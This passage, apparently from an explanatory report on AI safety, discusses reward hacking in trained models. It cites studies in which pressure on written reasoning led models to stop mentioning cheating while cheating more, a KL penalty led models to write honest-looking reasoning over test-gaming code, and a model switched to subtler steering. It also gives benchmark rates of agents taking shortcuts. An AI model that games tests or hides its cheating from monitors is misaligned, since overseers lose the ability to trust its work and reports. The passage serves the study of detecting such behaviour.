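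Training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning can also teach the model to conceal cheating. Google estimated this effect by analysing an existing small training run. Cheng quotes the results from the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

During this run, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

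If the 26 per cent rise reflects an equal rise in actual hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

In the first run, training made the model write about hacking less often, while the signs of hacking in its solutions increased. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so direct pressure on the reasoning most likely caused the drop. The first run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But it shows how a model can learn to conceal misbehaviour without planning to.

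A penalty meant for another purpose can have a similar effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's work on reward hacking and tested adding a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour. The models still learned to cheat on programming tests, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Models trained without the penalty misbehaved more on other tests. The penalty therefore seems to have limited the spread of misbehaviour while making the cheating harder to see.

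Fixes are more likely to last when they remove the reward for the misbehaviour, as the white lines did for the robot hand and Cursor's changed reward did for its coding model. When Williams and colleagues filtered out false claims about bookings, the reward for hiding errors remained, and the model switched to subtler steering.

Some recent models cheat much less than others. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes* (2026), on the French technology site Developpez.com, covers a comparison of 20 models by the AI security company Gray Swan. The test measures how often agents take a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8 per cent of trials and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8 per cent. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are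 far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

These results are better evidence of real repair than a fall in suspicious words, because they concern what the models did. They also show that highly capable models do not have to cheat often. But the test would count any shortcut it failed to detect as honest work. A low cheating rate would therefore be more convincing if it also held for loopholes the developers did not know about during training.
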